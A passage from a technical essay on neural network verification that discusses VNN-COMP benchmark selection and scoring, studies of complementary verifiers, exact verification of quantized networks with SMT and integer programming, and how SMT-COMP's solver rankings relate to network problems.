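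Konstantin Kaulen, the developer of SuperSimple, built another benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, by running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Of these, 2,994 timed out. The benchmark contains 12 instances that took up to 10 seconds, 12 that took 10 to 100 seconds, 18 that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and 18 that timed out. These instances cover a good range of difficulty for α,β-CROWN, but they might be uniformly hard or easy for another tool.

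For ViT, α,β-CROWN's developers removed the images that a CROWN-like method could verify and those for which a standard search found a counterexample. Because of the second filter, a tool that wrongly reports "holds" is unlikely to be caught. In 2026 ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported that all 200 ViT properties hold. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, and no other tool proved more. ACT may have made a real advance, but the benchmark has too few known violations to distinguish an advance from a bug. In 2024, α,β-CROWN's developers had already discovered that Marabou was unsound on this benchmark. ACT's result also lowered every other tool's score. α,β-CROWN, for example, received 61.5 points for ViT instead of 100.

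### How the voting limits the bias

A benchmark enters the regular track, which determines the main ranking, if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. A team therefore needs votes from its rivals to get its own benchmark in. Benchmarks with fewer votes, but at least one, go to the extended track, which is ranked separately. In 2024, 2025 and 2026 every proposed benchmark got at least one vote, so all of them entered one of the two tracks.

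The benchmark selection for 2026 is encouraging, because at least some teams must have voted for benchmarks on which their own tools would score no points. Seven of the nine extended benchmarks of 2025 moved to the regular track, including traffic sign recognition, where only three tools scored any points, and VGGNet16, where only four did.

The competition's timing also limits how closely developers can tune their tools to the benchmarks. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the vote for 29 May and the tool deadline for 30 June, which gave developers about a month to adapt their tools to the chosen benchmarks. But proposers must supply a program that generates instances from a random seed, and in 2024 and 2025 teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final instances. A developer could therefore tune a tool to a kind of problem but not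 to the exact instances, at least where the generator draws new ones.

### Instances that are too easy or too hard

An impartial benchmark can still provide little information about the tools. In 2026, nine tools tied on LinearizeNN by solving all 60 instances. No tool proved any property for traffic sign recognition, though α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.

Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. The tool searches for a counterexample by moving the input step by step towards a violation. If this fails, it computes linear bounds and stops. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%. On malbeware, a malware classification benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 instances, more than eight of the other eleven tools did, so this benchmark can hardly measure progress any longer.

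ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, responds to this problem. It replaces stable ReLUs in an existing instance with unstable ones, which makes the instance harder to verify without changing the network's function. A ReLU is stable if its input has the same sign throughout the region, in which case a verifier never needs to split it.

The small network from the first section can illustrate the idea. Write s for x1 + 4x2, which lies between 2.5 and 3, so that ReLU(s) equals s. The same value can also be written with two unstable ReLUs:

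s = ReLU(s − 2.75) − ReLU(2.75 − s) + 2.75

The first ReLU is active only when s is above 2.75, and the second only when s is below 2.75. Linear bounds like Neurify's replace the first ReLU with its lower bound, (s − 2.75)/2, and the second with its upper bound, (3 − s)/2. The right-hand side is then at least s − 0.125. This reduces the lower bound on the network's output from 2.525 to 2.4, which is too low to prove the required 2.51. The network still computes the same function, but the verifier must now find tighter bounds or start splitting.

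The new network computes the same function as the old one over the real numbers, but in floating point, subtracting 2.75 from s and adding it back may not return exactly s. A tool that models rounding would have to treat the two networks as different, and the correct verdict could in principle change. Real arithmetic therefore also makes it easy to construct harder instances with known equivalents.

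Li and Nguyen's benchmark contains 120 instances, some original and some modified, from four older benchmarks that include ACAS Xu. The modified instances get three times the original time limit. In 2026 the results spread out well below the top:

| Tool | Properties proved (of 96) | Counterexamples found (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 |
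| PyRAT | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 |

The benchmark separates tools that can split efficiently from those that can't, but it was not hard enough to separate the best two. NeuralSAT, from Nguyen's own group, finished behind both, so the proposers gained no obvious advantage.

### Whether one tool dominates

König raises a different objection, that a ranking by total score suggests the winner is the best choice everywhere. This would apply even to perfectly chosen benchmarks. Two tools with similar totals may solve the same instances or entirely different ones, and the totals don't show which.

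König compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the verification literature. Of these, 41 recognise handwritten digits from MNIST and 38 classify small photographs from CIFAR-10. For each network, König took 100 images and, in the main analysis, used the tools to check whether the network's classification stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.012, or about three of the 255 brightness steps. All tools ran with their default settings, as a typical user would run them, whereas teams in VNN-COMP adapt their tools to the benchmarks. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

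For networks with ReLUs and no pooling layers, the results were as follows:

| Verifiers | Images | Instances | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five on CPUs | MNIST | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| Five on CPUs | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| Three on graphics processors | MNIST | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| Three on graphics processors | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

Even among the three verifiers that run on graphics processors, which include α,β-CROWN, fewer than half of the solved instances were solved by all three. This alone does not prove that the tools complement each other, because one weak tool is enough to make the overlap small. König therefore also used two other measures. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only it solves. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the tools could be added to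 a collection. For counts of solved instances, this is the same as splitting one point per instance equally among the tools that solve it.

An invented example shows the difference. Tool A solves instances 1 to 7, tool B solves 1 to 6, and tool C solves only 8 and 9:

| Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 6 × ½ + 1 = 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 × ½ = 3 |
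| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

C solves the fewest instances but adds the most to the other two tools, while B adds nothing to A and C. The Shapley value gives B more credit because B would be valuable if A were unavailable.

With these measures, König found that the top verifiers strongly complemented each other and that none consistently dominated. The same was true in VNN-COMP 2022. On its fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN were both competitive, yet each solved many instances that the other could not. Running several verifiers should therefore give more answers than running any one of them.

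König's selection has biases too. The networks come from the same literature that supplies the competition, and many were published alongside a particular verifier. The verdicts are also lopsided. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances that a tool solved on graphics processors, 2,262 were violations, so for those networks the study mostly measures the search for counterexamples. For MNIST, 2,180 of the 2,308 solved instances were proofs.

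König also questions the comparison of CPUs with graphics processors. A CPU-based verifier can work on one instance per core, while a verifier on a graphics processor uses the whole device for a single instance. On a 64-core machine, solving many instances in parallel could be more efficient than solving them one at a time with all the cores. VNN-COMP's organisers list batch processing of instances among their ideas for future editions.

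The finding about complementary tools may also apply less to today's best verifiers. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances after its developers had adapted it to them. All the other tools together could have solved at most 209 more, or 6% of the total, and 77 of those are the ViT properties that only ACT may have proved.

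## The case for verifying the arithmetic that is deployed

A proof in exact arithmetic is about a function that no computer runs. In 32-bit floating point, the computed outputs usually differ very little from the exact ones, but many networks in cars, phones and embedded devices use 8-bit integers, which round coarsely. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, argue that a verifier for such networks has to model the rounding. They describe three ways a result over the reals can mislead. The real-valued network may satisfy a property that the quantized network violates, or the reverse. Both may also violate the property at different inputs, so that a counterexample for the real-valued network does not apply to the quantized one. On this view, tools should compete on what they can prove about the implemented network.

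Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić argue that a verification problem is not fully defined until someone chooses an interpretation of the network, such as real numbers, 32-bit floats or k-bit integers. They concede that most networks run in 32-bit floating point and that methods for verifying this arithmetic are extremely inefficient. Their work, like most in this line of research, therefore deals with quantized networks.

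The main argument for exact arithmetic, that a network file defines one function over the reals but many in finite precision, also does not apply to quantized networks. It holds for floating point, but in fixed point every machine that uses the same formats and rounding computes the same function, as long as nothing overflows.

### One neuron as a formula

A small network from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, shows how this arithmetic works. Its numbers have four fractional bits, so the program stores each one as an integer that counts sixteenths. The first neuron has the weights 9 and −20, which stand for 0.5625 and −1.25, and no bias. For the input (0.616, 0.114), the program calculates:

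| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the inputs | 0.616 × 16 = 9.856 and 0.114 × 16 = 1.824, rounded | 10 and 2 |
| Multiply | 9 × 10 and −20 × 2 | 90 and −40 |
| Accumulate | 90 − 40 | 50 |
| Shift right by four bits | 50 / 16 = 3.125, without the fraction | 3 |
| Add the bias | 3 + 0 | 3 |
| Clamp to the range 0 to 63 | 3 is within the range | 3 |

Both factors are in units of 1/16, so their products are in units of 1/256. Dropping the last four bits converts the result back to units of 1/16, so 50, which is 110010 in binary, becomes 11, which is 3 in decimal. The clamp's lower bound acts as the ReLU, and its upper bound keeps the output within six bits. The neuron outputs 3/16, or 0.1875, while the original real-valued neuron outputs 0.217.

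A verifier has to cover every input in a region, so it writes the same steps with variables. Giacobbe and colleagues use three variables per neuron:

s = 9·x1 − 20·x2

t = b + (s >> 4)

y = 0 if t is negative, 63 if t is at least 63, and t otherwise

Each variable is a bit-vector, a fixed-length row of bits, and ">> 4" means a right shift by four bits. The complete formula combines these lines for all neurons with the input limits and the negation of the property. An SMT solver then searches for bits that satisfy the whole formula. Any solution is a counterexample that the quantized program will reproduce exactly, and if there is none, the property holds. To search exhaustively, the solver typically translates every addition and multiplication into a circuit of logic gates and passes the result to a SAT solver, which handles formulas of true-or-false variables.

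The formula must round exactly as the program does. Giacobbe and colleagues define the shift step as rounding towards zero, but the shift in their formula rounds down, which can give a different result for negative sums. For example, dividing a sum of −40 by 16 gives exactly −2.5. Rounding towards zero gives −2 and the shift gives −3, so with a bias of 3 the neuron outputs 1 or 0 respectively.

### Balanced sums and bounded values

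Real networks have much longer sums. In a network for MNIST digits, each neuron in the first layer adds up 784 products, one per pixel. The product of two 6-bit numbers needs up to 12 bits, and a sum of 784 products needs up to 10 more. A program usually adds the products to a running total one at a time. A formula that copies this order contains a chain of 783 additions, and the first product passes through all of them before it reaches the result.

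Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into halves, split each half again, and so on. There are still 783 additions, but no product passes through more than ten. They observe that this helps solvers but don't explain why. Balancing can also make the formula smaller if each partial sum gets only as many bits as it may need. Partial sums then average about 14 bits, compared with about 21 in the chain. The new order is valid because integer addition without overflow is associative. Baranowski, He and colleagues (2020) point out in *An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic* that addition remains associative if sums wrap around on overflow, but not if they stick at the largest value.

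*Neural Model Checking* (2024) quantizes networks so that an SMT solver can check them. In the paper's experiments, negative numbers significantly slowed the solver Bitwuzla, so the paper used an encoding that multiplies only non-negative numbers and subtracts once at the end.

Bounds on intermediate values simplify the formula further. Suppose that each input of the small network may change by up to 4 sixteenths, so that x1 lies between 6 and 14 and x2 between 0 and 6. Then s lies between −66 and 126, which fits into 8 bits instead of the 14 that the general rule would reserve. After the shift, t is at most 7, so the case "63 if t is at least 63" cannot occur and the verifier can delete it. The network's second neuron computes 24·x1 + 17·x2, which lies between 144 and 438. Its t lies between 9 and 27, so the verifier can delete both special cases and keep only the sum and the shift.

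Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić introduced both simplifications, along with a third that reuses multiplications. For example, if the formula already contains 3x, a single shift gives 6x. They then tested the verifier on 391 MNIST instances, switching off one technique at a time. With all three, it solved 318. It solved 316 without reusing multiplications and 315 without the shorter bit-vectors, but only 88 without deleting impossible cases. Shrinking the formula therefore helped mainly where it removed decisions. They suspect that the other two techniques make variables depend on each other in ways that hinder the quick local search that their solver, Boolector, runs first.

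### The bit-vector verifiers

Giacobbe and colleagues were the first to handle several bits in a complete verifier for quantized networks. Earlier ones covered only binarized networks, whose weights have a single bit. Their main test network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They checked 300 MNIST images, allowing each pixel to change by one or two brightness steps, with up to 16 hours per image. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2021) later extended the work on binarized networks to networks that mix binarized and ordinary parts.

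On the 6-bit version, balancing the sums cut Boolector's median time from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. With 7 or more bits, the unbalanced formula always timed out, while the balanced one took a median of nearly nine hours at 10 bits. The solvers Z3, CVC4 and Yices failed even on the 6-bit network. A year later, Yices was the fastest solver in experiments by Sena and colleagues, so the best solver seems to depend heavily on how the formula is written. Few people would deploy the network behind the 18-minute figure, since at 6 bits it classified only 73% of the images correctly.

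The method reached its limit on a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits, the verifier proved 99% of the tested images robust, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every instance timed out.

Giacobbe and colleagues had no comparable tool to time their method against, so they compared its running time only with that of their own unbalanced encoding. They also compared its verdicts with those of Reluplex, an exact-arithmetic verifier, and with the results of a gradient attack that searches for counterexamples in quantized networks. The attack missed some violations at 6 to 9 bits, including about a tenth of those at 7 bits, but missed none at 10 bits. This is a good argument for complete verification of networks with very few bits, because an attack's failure to find a counterexample is weaker evidence of robustness in those networks.

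The same encoding can also compare two runs of a network. Giacobbe and colleagues joined two copies of a network that predicts students' maths scores and required their inputs to match in everything except gender. With the network quantized to 7 bits, they showed that gender alone changes the prediction by at most 17 points out of 100.

Baranowski and colleagues proposed a theory to serve as a common language for such problems, because existing verifiers for fixed-point programs each defined the arithmetic in their own way and were hard to compare. The theory specifies the total number of bits, the number of fractional bits, whether results round up or down, and whether results that overflow wrap around or stay at the limit. It also specifies that rounding happens before the overflow check. For example, the largest number in an unsigned format with three bits, two of them fractional, is 1.75.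 A result of 1.875 that rounds up becomes 2, which then wraps around to 0. If the overflow check came first, 1.875 would pass it and then round up to 2, which the format can't represent.

Baranowski and colleagues hoped that a shared theory would allow fair comparisons and shared benchmarks, as they thought the SMT theory of floating point had done. They compared solvers and encodings rather than neural network verifiers. They translated 218 floating-point benchmarks from SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, into fixed point with four combinations of rounding and overflow. Translating the problems into bit-vectors usually worked better than translating them into real arithmetic, especially when numbers wrapped around on overflow, as they already do in bit-vector arithmetic. No two solvers gave contradictory answers. The paper's neural networks were demonstrations with 8-bit arithmetic.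 One with 8 hidden neurons balanced a pole on a cart, and another with 16 predicted maths scores.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić compared their improved encoding with that of Giacobbe and colleagues, on 6-bit networks. They ran the older encoding with two SAT solvers, Lingeling and the newer CaDiCaL, and their own with CaDiCaL. On MNIST, the three combinations solved the following numbers of instances:

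| Largest change per pixel | Instances | Older encoding, Lingeling | Older encoding, CaDiCaL | Improved encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The paper's claim of a speed-up of three orders of magnitude compares the older encoding run with Lingeling, which had a median time of 8,803 seconds, with the improved encoding, which had a median of 5. With CaDiCaL, the older encoding had a median of 2,798 seconds, so the improved encoding itself accounts for a factor of about 560. Its real advantage is probably larger, because the medians cover only the instances that each combination of encoding and solver solved, and the improved encoding solved many more hard ones.

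*QNNVerifier*, which was developed from the 2021 comparison with Marabou and Neurify, accepts more kinds of network. It reads several file formats, handles floating point as well as fixed point, and replaces smooth activation functions with look-up tables. The supplied tables for tanh and sigmoid are accurate to within 0.002. A proof applies only to programs that use the same tables, so a program that computes tanh another way needs a separate argument. The published evaluation does not include the bit-vector verifiers. According to the *QNNVerifier* paper, the earlier studies had released no source code, although Baranowski and colleagues state that their implementation is public.

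### Integer programming

Zhang and colleagues replaced the SMT solver with an integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. Rounding and clamping turn the sum into a step function, which is not linear, so their method, QVIP, gives each step a variable that is 0 or 1 and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1.

The first neuron of the small network has 64 possible outputs, so it needs 64 of these variables, v0 to v63. The output is 0·v0 + 1·v1 + … + 63·v63, and two inequalities force the chosen step to match the sum. A sum of 50 gives the quotient 3.125, which lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so v3 must be 1 and the output is 3. For the region considered above, interval bounds limit the output to between 0 and 8, so only nine of the 64 variables are needed. The commercial solver Gurobi then searches for a violation.

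QVIP's evaluation compares two verifiers for quantized networks on the same networks and regions. The opponent was the improved bit-vector tool of Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić. With one thread and two hours per instance, and with pixel changes of up to 1, 2, 3 or 4, the tools solved:

| 6-bit network | Images | Instances | Bit-vector tool | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-64-10 | MNIST | 391 | 315 | 391 |
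| 784-100-10 | MNIST | 393 | 108 | 366 |
| 784-64-32-10 | MNIST | 196 | 24 | 122 |
| 784-64-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 264 | 193 | 263 |

The bit-vector tool took about 49,000 seconds in total on the instances it solved. QVIP took 146 seconds on the same instances, which is about 340 times as fast. QVIP also solved some instances with pixel changes of up to 30.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić may well have obtained their results on a simpler network than their paper describes. Zhang and colleagues took the first and last networks in the table from that paper, and the numbers of instances match exactly. But the paper describes a 784-64-32-10 network, which has two hidden layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues list one. On the 784-64-32-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, the bit-vector tool solved 12% of the instances, compared with 81% on the earlier network, though part of this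 gap could come from the training.

Even in this comparison, the two tools may not have used identical arithmetic. According to the published definitions, the bit-vector tool rounds sums down and QVIP rounds them to the nearest integer, so a quotient of 7.875 becomes 7 in the first and 8 in the second. If the programs follow these definitions, the tools verified slightly different functions. This is unlikely to explain a factor of 340, but it could change individual verdicts.

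*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) objects that earlier tools don't support the quantization that developers use. PyTorch, a common framework for building networks, stores a real number γ as the integer round(γ/s + z), where the scale s can be any positive number and z is the integer that stands for zero. With s = 0.02 and z = 10, for example, 0.5 becomes 35. When the program multiplies such numbers and adds the products, it has to rescale the sum by a ratio of scales, such as 0.02 × 0.01 / 0.03. This ratio is rarely a power of two, so the program usually can't rescale with a bit shift.

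Their verifier, EQV, also uses integer programming to model this scheme. It uses a single whole-number variable that must lie within half a unit of the exact value, plus four 0-or-1 variables for the clamp, instead of one variable per step of the staircase. An 8-bit output has 256 steps, so this can greatly reduce the number of variables.

EQV also tries two methods that need less computation. It calculates bounds with Marabou after adding half a unit of slack for each rounding and rewriting the clamp as two ReLUs. It also searches for counterexamples by following the gradient. Rounding makes this difficult because it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so EQV calculates with the rounded values but uses the gradient of the unrounded function.

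Huang and colleagues tested EQV on seven MNIST networks. On the largest, 784-512-512-10, EQV settled 89% of the instances with a radius of 4, given 30 minutes each, but only 18% with a radius of 8. This network has 1,818 neurons, more than twice as many as the largest that QVIP handled (894), although the paper describes it as more than twice as large as any that previous methods had handled, and the convolutional network of Giacobbe and colleagues had 2,238.

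The comparison with QVIP looks one-sided. On a 784-100-100-10 network with a radius of 4, QVIP timed out on all 100 images after 300 seconds each, and EQV on three. But QVIP cannot read PyTorch's scheme, so the two tools received networks with different weights and different arithmetic, and Huang and colleagues call the experiment "only intended for reference". Their comparison of EQV with its own parts is more informative:

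| Network and radius | Integer programming alone | With bounds | With bounds and gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-512-512-10, radius 4 | 97 | 16 | 15 |
| 784-100-10, radius 16 | 57 | 60 | 15 |

The numbers are timeouts out of 100. The bounds provided nearly all the benefit for small regions, where most properties hold. They did not help for large regions, where most properties fail and the gradient search was decisive.

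Based on these published results, EQV is the strongest exact verifier for quantized networks, although the evidence that it outperforms QVIP is indirect. Recent papers, including *SimCert* (2026) and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), study the related problem of how much a compressed network can differ from the original. The zonotopic paper still cites both QVIP and EQV.

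Unlike bit-vector solvers, Gurobi calculates in floating point and tolerates small violations of the constraints, so its answers can be wrong even though the integer programming encodings are exact. By default it accepts 0.00001 as 0. Both encodings multiply some 0-or-1 variables by a very large constant, and if that constant is a million, the tolerance loosens a constraint by 10 units. Users can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple check for a proof.

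### Small networks and single formats

The obvious objection to these tools is that they handle only small networks. EQV's largest has about 670,000 parameters and classifies images of 28 by 28 pixels, while α,β-CROWN proves properties of a network with 138 million. Supporters can reply that a proof about the large real-valued network doesn't cover its 8-bit version. This reply is convincing for microcontrollers, where networks have to be small anyway, but less so for cars. The papers on the improved encoding, QVIP and EQV all cite Tesla's driving chip, which is designed for 8-bit networks, but networks that interpret camera images are surely far too large for any of these tools.

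A proof also holds for only one number format. Giacobbe and colleagues show that a property can hold at one precision and fail at both a higher and a lower one, so a developer who changes the number of bits has to verify the network again. Supporters answer that a device runs only one version of its network, so one proof is enough.

To verify deployed arithmetic, the verifier's arithmetic must match the device's, which can be complicated. *Feature-aware attention convolutional neural network for efficient pulmonary fibrosis classification* describes a network for lung scans that runs on a programmable chip and uses 14 fixed-point formats, from 8-bit intermediate values to a 40-bit accumulator. *QNNVerifier* allows only one format per network. The bit-vector encodings could in principle give each stage its own format, but their published tests used much more uniform formats.

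The model and the device can also differ on overflow. Giacobbe and colleagues assume that sums always have enough bits, which is reasonable for the 32-bit registers that commonly hold sums of 8-bit products. However, *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* describes software that calculates with numbers only twice as wide as the inputs. For 8-bit inputs, the largest value is therefore 32,767. The product of −128 and −128 is 16,384, so adding two such products gives 32,768, which overflows. A given network's weights may never produce sums this large, and interval bounds could prove that they don't. Without that check, a proof that assumes sums always have enough bits does not cover the program.

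The networks in these evaluations also fall short of the approach's own standard, which is to verify the arithmetic that is deployed. Researchers trained most of them on MNIST to test verifiers, in formats that suited the encoding. EQV comes closest to deployed arithmetic because it takes networks as PyTorch quantizes them.

A developer could also combine both approaches by proving a property over the reals with some margin and then showing that quantization changes the output by less than that margin. This would make the fast exact-arithmetic tools useful for quantized networks. Zhang and colleagues rejected this route for two reasons. The available methods for comparing two networks are incomplete, so they can fail to confirm a property that holds. A real-valued network may also violate a property that its quantized version satisfies, in which case there is no proof to carry over.

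## SMT-COMP and what its rankings say about neural network problems

All solvers in SMT-COMP, the competition for SMT solvers, get the same mathematical problem, because SMT-LIB, the language of its formulas, gives each operation a fixed mathematical meaning. Roy and colleagues contrast this with VNN-LIB, whose queries depend on a separate ONNX file. An SMT-LIB file is self-contained, so a formula about a network has to include the whole network.

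Each file declares a logic, which determines the kinds of numbers and operations it may use. In three of these logics, the term x1 + 4x2 from the small network of Sena and colleagues looks like this, where "four" stands for the number 4 in the chosen format:

| Logic | Numbers | The term x1 + 4x2 |
|---|---|---|
| QF_LRA | real numbers | `(+ x1 (* 4.0 x2))` |
| QF_BV | rows of bits | `(bvadd x1 (bvmul four x2))` |
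| QF_FP | floating point | `(fp.add RNE x1 (fp.mul RNE four x2))` |

QF means the formula contains no "for all" or "there exists", and LRA stands for linear real arithmetic. The bit-vector operations wrap around on overflow. In the last row, RNE means rounding to the nearest number, with ties going to the even one. Since fp.add takes two numbers at a time, the file also fixes the order of additions, which ONNX leaves open.

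The file may still not match the deployed program. Giacobbe and colleagues defined a rounding step one way and encoded it another, so a solver could answer their formula correctly and still be wrong about a program that follows the definition. Because the file also fixes the encoding, a solver competition can't reward better encodings, such as balanced sums, although they account for much of the progress on quantized networks.

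### How SMT-COMP selects its formulas

SMT-COMP began in 2005. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets out the current rules. The organisers group related logics into divisions and rank the solvers in each. In the main track, called Single Query, a solver reads one formula and returns "sat", "unsat" or "unknown". It has 20 minutes on a four-core processor with about 30 gigabytes of memory.

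The formulas come from the SMT-LIB library, to which anyone can contribute. SMT-LIB calls a single formula a benchmark, whereas a VNN-COMP benchmark is a set of instances. For 2026, the organisers removed every formula that all solvers had solved in less than a second in earlier competitions. They then limited the number from each logic:

| Formulas in the logic | Formulas selected |
|---|---|
| up to 300 | all |
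| 301 to 600 | 300 |
| 601 to 1,000 | half |
| n, if more than 1,000 | 500 + (n − 1,000)/10 |

A logic with 40,000 formulas therefore contributes 4,400. In logics with more than 600 formulas, the organisers first pick one from each new family (related formulas, often from the same application), then draw the rest at random. The random seed depends partly on a stock index that opens after the deadline for solvers, so the organisers can't steer the draw. A program also scrambles each file slightly so that solvers can't recognise it.

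Competitors have less influence on this selection than in VNN-COMP, where they vote on the benchmarks. But a random draw reflects the library's makeup. Schurr, Bobot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* that such a draw over-represents large families, and that most logics have some huge ones.

### Errors first, then solved formulas, then time

In each division, the solver with the fewest errors wins. If solvers tie on errors, the number of solved formulas decides, then wall-clock time, then CPU time. A solver with a single wrong answer therefore ranks below every solver without errors, even one that solved nothing. VNN-COMP penalizes errors less, and a tool can make up for a wrong answer with 15 correct ones.

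This ranking uses the parallel score, which limits only wall-clock time. The sequential score also limits CPU time to 20 minutes. A solver that keeps four cores busy for six minutes uses 24 minutes of CPU time, so its answer counts for the parallel score but not for the sequential one. Separate rankings cover satisfiable formulas, unsatisfiable formulas and answers given within 24 seconds. Every verdict in the 2021 ACAS Xu comparison was "holds", so that comparison would have provided data only for the unsatisfiable ranking.

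For the overall ranking, a solver that solves n of a division's N formulas without error gets (n/N)² × log₁₀ N points, while a solver that makes any error gets −2 × log₁₀ N. In a division of 1,000 formulas, 900 correct answers earn 2.43 points, but a single wrong answer lowers the score to −6. Another ranking measures how much the solvers' combined performance would drop if one of them were removed, much like the marginal contribution in König's study.

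In the main track, a solver can answer "sat" without giving values that satisfy the formula. The Model-Validation Track requires these values, called a model, and the program Dolmen checks them against the formula. For a network formula, the model would contain the counterexample. The formula defines the arithmetic, so the check gives the same result on every machine, unlike the checks of some counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2025. The 2026 track has divisions for bit-vectors and linear real arithmetic but none for floating point.

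### The leading solvers

Quantized networks translate most naturally into bit-vectors. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), the winner was Bitwuzla-MachBV, a modified version of the solver Bitwuzla, which solved 10,523 of 10,703 formulas. Look-up tables for activation functions can add arrays to the formula, which puts it in QF_ABV. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_ABV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), the top two solvers were Bitwuzla, which solved 7,555 of 7,574 formulas, and Yices2, which solved 7,546.

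Schurr and colleagues compared how long each floating-point solver took on the same formulas over several years. Bitwuzla, cvc5, MathSAT and Z3, which all translate floating-point operations into bit-vectors, had similar patterns of solving times. COLIBRI, Colibri2 and XSat use other methods, and their patterns differed from this group's and from each other's. Floating-point solvers typically complement each other, so the competition winner may not be the best choice for a particular floating-point network.

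### Neural networks in the SMT-LIB library

These results would be more useful for neural networks if the library contained many neural network problems. It appears to have no family devoted to them, though nobody seems to have published a count. The 2025 release has 495,180 benchmarks in 287 families, and Schurr and colleagues classify the benchmarks by logic, family and origin, but not by whether they involve a network. Some network formulas may be in the library without a label, because software verifiers generated many of its formulas and could have produced some from a network's C code. A good way to start looking for them would be to search the file headers, which can describe each benchmark's application.

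Even a sizeable new family would have little weight. Suppose a logic with 40,000 formulas includes 100 about networks. The organisers would select 11% of the logic, or 4,400 formulas, of which about 11 would be about networks. In a race as close as QF_ABV's, where nine formulas separated the top two, those 11 could decide the winner, but the total would still give almost no indication of which solver handles networks better.

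Adding a family of benchmarks would still help, because the competition publishes results for individual formulas. If contributors encoded the same networks over the reals, in fixed point and in floating point, anyone could see how each solver performs in each arithmetic. SMT-COMP (2026) lists collecting relevant benchmarks among its goals, and the organisers give special mention to contributors whose new benchmarks they use.

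### Did the ranking predict the best solver?

Sena and colleagues' experiments offer a test of what a solver ranking based on other formulas predicts for neural networks. Their verifier, ESBMC, can pass its formulas to several solvers, and they tried four on their flower and vowel networks. The 156 problems covered three species with nine region sizes each and five vowels with five region sizes each, all at 8, 16 and 32 bits.

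Yices was clearly the fastest, in some cases by two orders of magnitude over Boolector. Bitwuzla, Boolector's successor, performed almost the same as Boolector. Z3 failed to complete most of the runs. The authors call it "impossible to know exactly why" Yices did best, but they suspect the reason is the logic of ESBMC's formulas, QF_AUFBV, which combines bit-vectors with arrays and uninterpreted functions (functions constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs). They cite SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_AUFBV division in the Single Query Track* (2020) as evidence that Yices was the best solver for this logic.

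| Solver | Solved in SMT-COMP 2020 (of 34) | On the flower and vowel networks |
|---|---|---|
| Yices2 | 25 | fastest |
| Z3 | 19 | failed on most runs |
| MathSAT | 17 | not tested |
| Bitwuzla | 14 | slower than Yices |
| CVC4 | 11 | not tested |
| Boolector | not listed | about the same as Bitwuzla |

The ranking predicted the winner correctly but put Z3 ahead of Bitwuzla, although Z3 was orders of magnitude slower. With only 34 formulas, this is weak evidence. Bitwuzla scored low because it left 20 formulas unsolved. Only four of these were timeouts and none ran out of memory, so it must have stopped early without an answer on the other 16. These early stops don't explain why it was slower than Yices on the networks.

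Choosing which logic's rankings to consult is not easy either. According to SMT-LIB, its maintainers typically file a formula under the smallest logic that covers it. A fixed-point network does not obviously need uninterpreted functions, so its formula might belong in QF_ABV, or in QF_BV if the network has no look-up tables. Bitwuzla won both logics in 2021, according to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_ABV logic in the Single Query Track* (2021) and *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2021). But Yices2 did best on unsatisfiable QF_BV formulas, which correspond to properties that hold. A developer could therefore have found support for either solver, depending on the logic and the expected verdict.

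The order in QF_AUFBV has since reversed. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_AUFBV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) shows that Bitwuzla solved 65 of 75 formulas and Yices2 solved 61. Both solved 40 unsatisfiable formulas, so Bitwuzla's lead comes entirely from satisfiable ones.

Sena and colleagues rightly chose Yices based on their own tests and used the ranking only to explain the result. The networks in those tests had at most 14 hidden neurons and used look-up tables for smooth activation functions. But they also used Yices for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Another solver might have been faster on these, in which case the comparison with Marabou and Neurify understated what ESBMC could do.

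### Other solver comparisons on networks

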